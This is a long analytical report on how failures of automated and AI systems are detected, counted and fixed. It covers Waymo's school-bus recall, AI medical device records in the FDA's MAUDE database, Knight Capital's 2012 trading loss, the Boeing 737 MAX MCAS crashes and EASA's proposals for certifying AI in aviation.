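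| December 10 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix. |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles. |

Waymo traced the fault to a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions.

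NHTSA uses a recall query to check whether an earlier recall worked. It opened this one because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it has made "significant improvements" and has "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

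### Did the fix help?

The violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent, even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo's cars ran the faulty release for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Their weekly mileage also roughly doubled, from 2 million miles in October 2025 to about 4 million by spring 2026. If the cars had passed 20 of the 1,000 stopped buses they met before the fix and 28 of the 7,000 they met afterwards, the rate would have fallen from 2% to 0.4%, yet 58% of the incidents would have come after the fix.

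Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers, because the total count is confidential in NHTSA's summary. Public reports also don't show a majority of incidents after the fix. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported six cases in Atlanta, the latest on November 11. All six, and most of Austin's cases, came before the fix was complete. NHTSA must therefore have counted later incidents, or incidents elsewhere, that the two districts had not publicised by that winter.

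The early evidence from Austin was ambiguous. Some of the five violations after November 5 may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, an increase of five in eight weeks, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old average of 1.5 violations a week would have produced 7.5. At that rate, five or fewer would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

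Waymo's claim of no citations from April to early November 2026, if correct, is good evidence that the citation rate fell sharply. The 12 citations linked to the original fault came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks in the later period would have produced about 34 citations. If there were none, the rule of three would put the current rate below 0.15 a week with 95% confidence, less than a tenth of the earlier rate.

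This claim assumes that schools and police kept looking for violations and issuing citations as they had before. A car can also pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first case that Waymo identified. Even if the claim is correct, it leaves the violations between November and March unexplained.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of those violations had a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the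 federal accident investigator.

The November fix was meant to keep cars from moving off just because they seemed to be in the way. It could have worked as designed and still not have prevented this violation. Waymo's engineers may reasonably regard the two cases as separate faults, but both put a child crossing the road in the same danger.

There may have been a second cause from the start. Waymo says the faulty behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's six cases go back to May. If any of them happened before August 20, the recall report's explanation cannot account for it.

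### Why the crash figures did not reveal the fault

When NHTSA opened its investigation, it listed no crashes, injuries or deaths. The crash order did not require reports because there had been no collisions, so the agency learned of the problem from the media. Even one more serious crash would have lowered Waymo's advantage over human drivers in such crashes only from 95% to 93%.

Waymo answered the complaints partly by citing its overall record, with a spokesperson telling The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure is relevant to the cars' general safety, and it may help explain why nobody was hurt, since Waymo says its pedestrian detection kept working while the cars passed the buses. But a child who steps out from behind a bus gives any driver little time to brake, and the rule exists so that safety does not depend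 on braking in time.

Human drivers often break this rule too. Austin's schools have reported thousands of violations in a school year, the vast majority by people, according to School Bus Fleet. On January 12, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported Waymo's claim in December 2025 that its fix had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations. That may be true, but a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and Waymo's thousands of cars are a small part of the traffic in the cities where they drive.

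An Austin official named Pickford said in The Texas Tribune (2026) that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket changes at most one human driver's behaviour. It doesn't change how a Waymo drives until engineers change the software, and that change then affects every car.

### Gates, chains and lane changes

Some faults show up in crash reports. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating collisions between Waymo's cars and stationary or semi-stationary objects, using reports filed under the crash order. In May 2025, Waymo issued a recall over collisions with gates and chains.

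Avride, a smaller company that works with Uber, had a broader problem. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 6, 2026, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which caused a minor injury. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in all 16. The Machine Record lists three patterns that concerned the agency: cars changed lanes into other vehicles or their paths, failed to slow down for slow or stopped vehicles, and struck objects that partly blocked the lane. Avride replied that its incidents per mile had fallen steadily.

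In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles and was due to update the software in all of them by the end of the month. The recall covers software that may change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. That matches the first pattern but doesn't clearly cover the other two, which Avride may have corrected in other updates or may not regard as defects. Completing the recall would not by itself show that the causes of all 16 crashes have been fixed.

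### Why software fixes fail

A fix can be too narrow, because engineers usually start from the failures they know about, and cars meet stopped school buses in many different situations. The Atlanta car approached from a side street, while the Austin car in January was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus. The lights also vary. Waymo and the Austin district collected data together on different light patterns and conditions, but The Texas Tribune dates that work to December, after the fix was complete. Anyone who tested the fix only on the September cases would have been unlikely to notice a problem with an unfamiliar pattern of lights.

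An update can also introduce a new error, often by changing how two parts of the software interact. Waymo's feature for giving way to priority vehicles existed before the August release and had not previously made cars drive past school buses. It began to do so when combined with the new prediction method, which may well have been better on average. Engineers guard against such errors with regression tests, which rerun old situations on new software, but a test works only if someone has already thought of the situation and recorded the right response.

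Tests may also leave out part of what happens on the street. Waymo reported that it had successfully validated the November fix before installing it. A simulation can check whether a car stops and asks for help, but if the simulated helper always gives the right answer, the car will pass every time. The test would not account for mistakes a tired or hurried worker might make when looking at a video image from another state.

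### One update for every car

When a manufacturer recalls privately owned cars, it has to reach each owner, and some never respond. Waymo owns its cars and updated all 3,067 within 12 days. In April 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles over another fault, and all of them had received an interim remedy four days before the recall began, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Such a recall puts the fault on the public record, usually after the cars have been repaired.

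A mistake spreads through a fleet as quickly as a fix. Between mid-September and November 17, 2025, Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles, most of that time on the faulty release. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would take 1,500 years to cover that distance. The fault appeared in both Austin and Atlanta within weeks, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only the streets that person uses.

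Companies limit the risk by installing an update on a few cars first. This works well for common faults, but it would probably have missed this one. Twelve citations in 18 million miles is one for every 1.5 million miles. If Waymo had tried the August release on 5% of its fleet for a week, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles, with roughly a 6% chance of a citation. Waymo would have had to wait about ten weeks for a 50% chance of seeing one. Closely monitoring the cars' own records could shorten that wait, because they can reveal violations that nobody cites.

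### What would show that a fix worked

In a December 2025 letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for most of the necessary evidence. It requested the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, along with the software version, date and place of every incident, and when a car had requested remote help. With those figures, an analyst could calculate the share of stopped buses that cars passed illegally under each software version.

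Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. A fleet of 3,000 cars would reach that number in one school day if each car met one stopped bus. The encounters would have to include different cities, bus designs and directions of approach, because 3,000 easy cases would be little evidence of how the cars handle difficult ones.

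The count of encounters can't come from the cars alone. A car that fails to recognise a school bus may not log an encounter, so its worst failures would be missing from the counts of both incidents and encounters. Cameras on the buses provide an independent check because they record cars that pass whether or not the cars' software recognised the bus. A school district could give Waymo the times and places of a random sample of stops, and Waymo could then report what its cars did at each one.

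Analysts would also need to sort the remaining violations by cause. If the original fault were gone and remote workers' mistakes caused these violations, the remedy would be better training or a rule that the car waits regardless of the worker's answer. Someone should also check whether the fix causes the opposite error. Waymo's cars drove past school buses because of a feature meant to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, so making them wait longer could leave more of them blocking ambulances.

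## What do the records on AI medical devices show?

Nobody publishes figures on how much AI medical devices are used, comparable to a robotaxi fleet's mileage, but reports of device failures go into a public FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports on 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, an average of just over one per device.

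Two products account for 63% of those reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275). That leaves 349 reports for more than 800 other devices, so more than half of the devices must have none. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but this does not fit their own breakdown, in which the four largest product types account for 82%.

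The FDA sorts reports into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Of the 943 reports, 91% were malfunctions, 9% were injuries and two were deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, and their spouses had contacted the manufacturer. The first death turned out to be unrelated to the device. In the second case, the husband said his wife had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved.

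The injury label can also be misleading. In 2019 a patient received a reassuring result from software that analyses blood flow in the heart's arteries, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent care. The manufacturer concluded that an analyst had made the mistake and the software had worked. The case is not evidence of a faulty algorithm, but it is still a failure under the whole-system view of reliability, which counts the analyst as part of the system.

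A device with few reports can still have a serious fault. A platform for monitoring patients' hearts remotely had only two reports, but in both cases the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Many of the glucose monitor's 275 reports described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

### Why the reports cannot give a failure rate

MAUDE does not record how much a device is used, such as the number of tests run or patients monitored, so the number of reports alone cannot show whether a device is dangerous or just widely used.

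Adding the number of uses would help, but manufacturers also differ in what share of malfunctions they report. If one reports 80% of its malfunctions and another reports 20%, the first will look four times worse even if their products fail equally often. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two most-reported products may rank highest because their manufacturers are unusually diligent about reporting.

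Many reports also lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger for AI devices than for medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Place and date are especially important for AI because a model can work well at one hospital and poorly at another, and an update can change how it behaves everywhere. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. Without a place or date, an analyst cannot tell whether failures cluster at one hospital or began after an update. Manufacturers sometimes ask customers for the missing details, but some customers never reply.

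Finding reports on AI medical devices takes a lot of work. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes searches of several regulators' databases. Researchers had to screen reports by hand because the naming systems for devices have no codes for AI, and automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace this manual screening.

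A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports about AI devices from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may still involve AI faults, since a user who sees a wrong reading often cannot tell whether a sensor or a model caused it.

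### What the written accounts add

Researchers can learn more by reading the description in each report. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that an earlier analysis did this for 266 reports filed between 2015 and October 2021 and found that 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. The FDA's own labels classified only about 10% as injuries or deaths.

Most of that harm had little to do with AI. In 23 of the 43 cases of harm, a patient received extra X-rays, usually because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Across all reports, 82% involved problems with capturing data, mostly mechanical, and about 9% involved algorithm errors.

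Of the 18 reports about how people used a device, 10 described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 about the device itself. Five people checked a home heart monitor while having a heart attack, and it showed a normal rhythm. One of them put off seeking help because of the result. The monitor may have worked as intended, because it was designed to detect irregular rhythms and could not detect heart attacks.

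The gap between 56% and 13% probably makes users' mistakes look more dangerous than they are. The record includes many harmless malfunctions because of the FDA's rule on malfunctions, but a user's mistake that hurts nobody is less likely to be reported.

### Recalls and clinical studies

Recalls are firmer evidence than individual reports because somebody has decided that the product needs correcting. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days of authorisation. Recalls were about three times as common among devices without a clinical performance study:

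| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the first two rows, whose 95% intervals are about 1.5% to 4.4% and 5% to 12%. But the two groups may contain different kinds of product. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have clinical studies, some of the extra recalls may not be due to the missing studies.

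Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for such differences. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study, and 3.7% if it had one. The estimated risk was therefore about a third higher without a study, down from a threefold difference before the adjustment. Part of that reduction comes from the method, which pulls weakly supported effects towards zero so that noise is less likely to be mistaken for a finding.

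The estimates are very uncertain because the model included more than 30 characteristics but was fitted to only 43 recalls. The interval around the 4.9% runs from 1.6% to 16.8%. For a similar device with no clinical study and a use problem recorded in European safety notices, the estimated chance of recall was 48.8%, with an interval from 9.8% to 98.3%, which is too wide to guide a hospital's decision about a particular product.

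Ren and colleagues also set a fairly low standard for evidence of an association, a probability of at least 80% that the effect runs in the stated direction. The result for devices with missing information about studies met that standard. Their recall risk was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 (no difference). Even a firmly established association would not show that studies prevent recalls, because companies that pay for clinical studies may be more careful in other ways.

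Problems with use were about as common as software faults among the recalled devices. Of the 43 devices, 12 had at least one report or notice about use, 11 about software, and 10 about wrong or unexpected output. The same device can appear in all three groups. The researchers matched problems to devices, not to individual recalls, so a problem with use was not necessarily the reason for a recall.

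Misuse and software faults are often hard to tell apart. If a clinic uses a model on children when its developers tested it only on adults, the clinic has gone outside the model's operating bounds, and the model may give wrong results. One person could classify that as a use problem and another as an output problem. A clearer label or a check on the patient's age could prevent a repeat, but correcting the algorithm might not.

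### A sinus-surgery system before and after machine learning

The Reuters investigation examined TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people by November 2025. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

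Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations and has told the courts that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and the system in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI.

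The first period lasted three years and the second about four. Reports per year rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three to about 24. Reported injuries rose from one in the first period to ten in the second. If the true injury rate per year had stayed the same, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

That conclusion could change if surgeons performed more operations with TruDi in the second period. If the yearly number were four times that of the first period, the same split of injuries would occur by chance almost half the time, even with no change in the risk per operation. The ninefold rise in all reports would require a larger increase in use or an additional cause. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, but the system did gain new uses. Becker's Hospital Review's *J&J MedTech launches new sinus procedure tool at Mount Sinai* describes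 one addition, a powered blade that works with TruDi.

Faulty instruments are another possible cause. The table combines Reuters' account with Acclarent's launch announcement (2021) and three recall records: RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle*, RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023).

| Date | Event |
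|---|---|
| March 2019 | Acclarent recalls three lots of suction instruments because TruDi displays the direction of their tips incorrectly. |
| September 2021 | Acclarent launches the machine-learning software. |
| November 2021 | It recalls 1,543 suction instruments with incorrect calibration and names damage to the carotid artery as a possible result. |
| June 2022 | The first of the two patients who later sued has an operation. |
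| May 2023 | The second has an operation. |
| September 2023 | Acclarent recalls 141 units because TruDi displays the tip of a scraping instrument in the wrong place. |

The 2019 recall shows that TruDi could display an instrument incorrectly before it had any machine learning. The 2021 recall came six weeks after the launch, so simply comparing reports from before and after September 2021 mixes the effects of the new software with those of badly calibrated instruments. The FDA attributes the 2023 recall to a "Software Design Change" but does not specify whether the change involved machine learning.

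The way TruDi works also makes it hard to assign blame. The FDA's clearance summary for a 2023 version, reproduced by Innolitics, describes the tracking:

1. A pad near the patient creates a magnetic field.
2. The field induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument.
3. The system uses that current to calculate where the tip is.
4. It displays the tip on a scan taken before the operation.

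The machine learning is used for a different task, identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and planning the shortest valid route between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments, and a fault in the tracking or calibration would directly cause that error.

That does not rule out the AI as a cause. A route that passes too close to an artery could mislead a surgeon, and surgeons using the new blade rely on the AI navigation system to warn them when the blade approaches the brain or eyes. A software package can also disrupt functions that worked before, as Waymo's August 2025 release disrupted how its cars behaved around school buses.

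Some of the rise may reflect more reporting. The 2023 recall notice asked customers to tell the company about any further problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The same surgeon performed both of the operations at issue in the lawsuits, so the two cases are weaker evidence of a general fault than if different surgeons had been involved.

To separate these explanations, an investigator would need to know the number of operations each month, the software version and instrument used in each operation, and whether the AI features were on. A higher injury rate with the features on, for similar operations and instruments, would be evidence that the AI contributed to the injuries. An investigator cannot make that comparison from the public reports.

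### Failures that no single case reveals

A model that loses accuracy at a new hospital or over several years may never cause an event that anyone reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The model is badly wrong about the group, but no single healthy patient proves a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may also ignore it rather than report it.

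A well-known example involved Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records. Epic supplied a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis:

- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%.
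- Sepsis occurred in 843 of those, so about one alert in eight was correct.
- It missed the other 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%.

The model's discrimination score was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported scores as high as 0.83. It objected that the test had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If that is right, Epic's scores were a poor guide for any hospital that had not tuned the model.

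The patients can also change while the model stays the same. In the weeks after the first Covid-19 admissions, sepsis alerts more than doubled because the model had difficulty distinguishing the new infection from bacterial sepsis. Even without a new disease, a model can become less useful when it moves to a place where the condition is rarer. At Michigan, the sepsis model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and 17% of other stays. At the same rates, in a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, only about one alert in 26 would be correct.

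MAUDE probably would not have revealed any of this, because Epic's model was not an FDA-cleared device and each missed case would have looked like an ordinary late diagnosis.

The 2021 figures describe an older version of the model. Epic redesigned it in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before use. In 2024 the US health department published a rule requiring summaries, similar to nutrition labels, for predictive tools in certified health software. These changes make it easier for hospitals to anticipate a poor fit, but a hospital still has to compare predictions with outcomes to know how well a model works there.

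### Proposed reforms and objections

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers notify the FDA every three months if they have significantly retrained a model or the conditions of its use have substantially changed. These notices would include the model's accuracy for different groups of patients and whether similar patients receive similar results. Babic and colleagues also favour labels showing whom a model was trained and tested on, and would like independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report.

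Ren and colleagues recommend a unified system for monitoring devices after sale. Of the 16 devices that appeared in both MAUDE and the European safety notices, eight (50%) had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of devices in neither. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want hospitals to track harm and near misses per use, which would supply the missing data on how often devices are used. They also recommend testing a model on local patients before staff see its output.

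According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026), the FDA published final guidance in 2024 that lets manufacturers specify future model updates in advance, so they don't need a new submission for each one. In 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their time in use. Advance approval lets a manufacturer correct a drifting model sooner, but someone must first notice the drift.

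Regular updates would add to the FDA's workload. If the manufacturers of all 1,357 AI devices on its list filed every quarter, the agency would receive more than 5,400 updates a year. Reuters reported that one FDA unit had lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists, and another had lost about a third of its staff of 30. A government spokesperson replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting specialists. Babic and colleagues would require an update only after a substantial change, which would reduce the total. But they concede that "substantial" is vague, and they expect cautious companies to report too much.

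Manufacturers may also not know that anything has changed. A hospital that begins treating older patients has little reason to tell a software supplier, and Babic and colleagues accept that some such changes will go unnoticed. Pooling outcomes across hospitals would help detect the resulting decline in performance, but it would require sharing more patient data.

Waiting for an independent investigation before filing a report could delay an urgent warning. Regulators could avoid this by accepting a short initial report and adding the investigator's findings later, much as the EU AI Act lets providers complete a report in stages.

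A requirement for clinical studies would be more expensive. Most AI devices reach the American market without compulsory tests on patients, often because the manufacturer can cite similarity to an older product that doesn't use AI. If the whole difference in Ren and colleagues' raw figures were due to the studies, testing the 218 devices that had no clinical study would have reduced their recalls from 17 to about six, which is about 19 extra studies for each recall prevented. That could be worthwhile for software that guides surgery but excessive for a tool that sharpens images. This estimate leaves out any benefit to patients from finding faults that never lead to a recall.

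There is little evidence yet on whether closer oversight reduces harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review of 77 frameworks for governing AI in health care, which found that many had limited use in practice. They argue that hospitals should still adopt safeguards against known problems, but test whether those safeguards work. Requiring a place and date in every report would be an easier first step, because MAUDE already has fields for both.

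## What is known about failures in finance, aviation and industrial control?

Trading firms, airlines and power companies automated control decades before machine learning became common. The best evidence about failures still comes from this older software, which followed hand-written rules, and some of its failures are very well documented. Much less is known about the AI these companies are now adding. By comparison, public reports on AI medical devices at least go into one database. The latest British survey of AI in finance, the European aviation regulator's proposals and the American guidance for industrial plants describe how organisations use AI or should contain it, but none includes a count of AI failures.

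### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On August 1, 2012, SMARS made 45 minutes of unintended trades that cost Knight more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure back nine years (the SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US securities markets):

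1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how much of a customer's order SMARS had already filled. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely. Nobody retested it.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code reused a flag, or on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg.
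4. From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
5. On August 1, orders arrived with the flag switched on. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg.
6. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so new orders now activated it there as well.

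SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

Installing the update in stages probably could not have revealed the fault, because the exchange's programme did not open until August 1. But Knight had a warning that morning, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

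Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Some fixes to driverless cars have likewise addressed only the failure that had already happened.

### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. The firm must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

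Knight's controls did not cover this failure. Its price cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop SMARS. Knight's main monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, SMARS would have hit a working $2 million limit within a second and a $100 million limit in about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so a $100 million limit might have reduced the loss to roughly $7 million.

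A pre-trade limit blocks new orders, while a kill switch cancels orders waiting at an exchange. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it, so staff tried to repair it while it was still trading.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule, which had applied for a year before the accident. Knight's compliance staff had listed the company's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

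### How much AI decides in British finance

The latest survey evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint study with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results for the 105 firms, which could choose more than one answer:

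| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

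Software may act alone in finance more often than these figures suggest. SMARS only carried out customers' orders under fixed rules, so an AI agent doing the same job would probably belong in the second row, with 46% of firms. Agents are also only one kind of AI. In the Bank's 2024 survey, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. That 2% is a share of uses, while the matching 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the match does not show that the use of autonomous AI has stayed the same.

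Many firms may have trouble noticing a failure. Although 94% had company-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore affect many banks at once.

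Limits on each firm offer less protection when many firms make the same mistake. If 50 firms each have a $100 million limit and their agents all react to the same signal by selling, they can sell $5 billion of shares without any firm exceeding its limit. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of this kind of interaction in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a simulation by Wharton School researchers, trading programs that did not communicate could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other's trades. *The Mills Review* from the FCA similarly predicts that the risk will shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system as firms delegate more.

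### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, 189 on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS used no machine learning, and it failed like this:

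1. Sensors on either side of the nose measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wings lose lift. MCAS used only one of the two sensors on each flight.
2. The sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, so MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to lower the nose.
3. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch. But MCAS started again about five seconds after they released it, because the false reading was still there.
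4. Each movement had a limit, but the limit reset every time. Repeated movements could push the stabiliser close to the end of its range.

MCAS worked as specified, so its code could have passed a test against the specification. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and counter it within seconds. But the false sensor reading also set off several other warnings at once, and Boeing had not told Lion Air's pilots that MCAS existed. The system of sensor, software and crew was brittle, even though the plane had flown normally for more than a year.

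The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, but their report left out important details, and the airline kept the plane in service. After the crash, the US regulator, the FAA, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The second crash happened less than five months after the first.

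The revised MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both sensors and turns itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. With two sensors, a system can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so a system that must keep working needs a third. Two are enough for MCAS because pilots can fly the plane without it. It also acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it.

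### How Europe proposes to certify learned components

Aviation engineers normally break a system's requirements into smaller ones, then trace each of them to the code and tests that satisfy it. This is difficult with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and no particular line of code makes it recognise a runway in rain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore developing additional requirements for learned components. In a conference paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels:

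| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists people with information or decisions |
| 2 | Makes automatic decisions or takes actions under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

EASA expects near-term uses of AI to be "incremental rather than dramatic", such as assisting pilots and air traffic controllers or predicting when parts need maintenance. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the agency's first formal proposal, published in November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2. A second, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was moving towards such requirements by September.

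EASA suggests that regulators ask an applicant for several kinds of evidence:

- the conditions the system is meant for, and what nobody should use it for
- how the applicant chose and labelled the data, and whether the data represent real operations
- test results for normal, abnormal and borderline conditions
- what the human is expected to do, including how to override the system
- how the operator will detect drift and unexpected behaviour in service.

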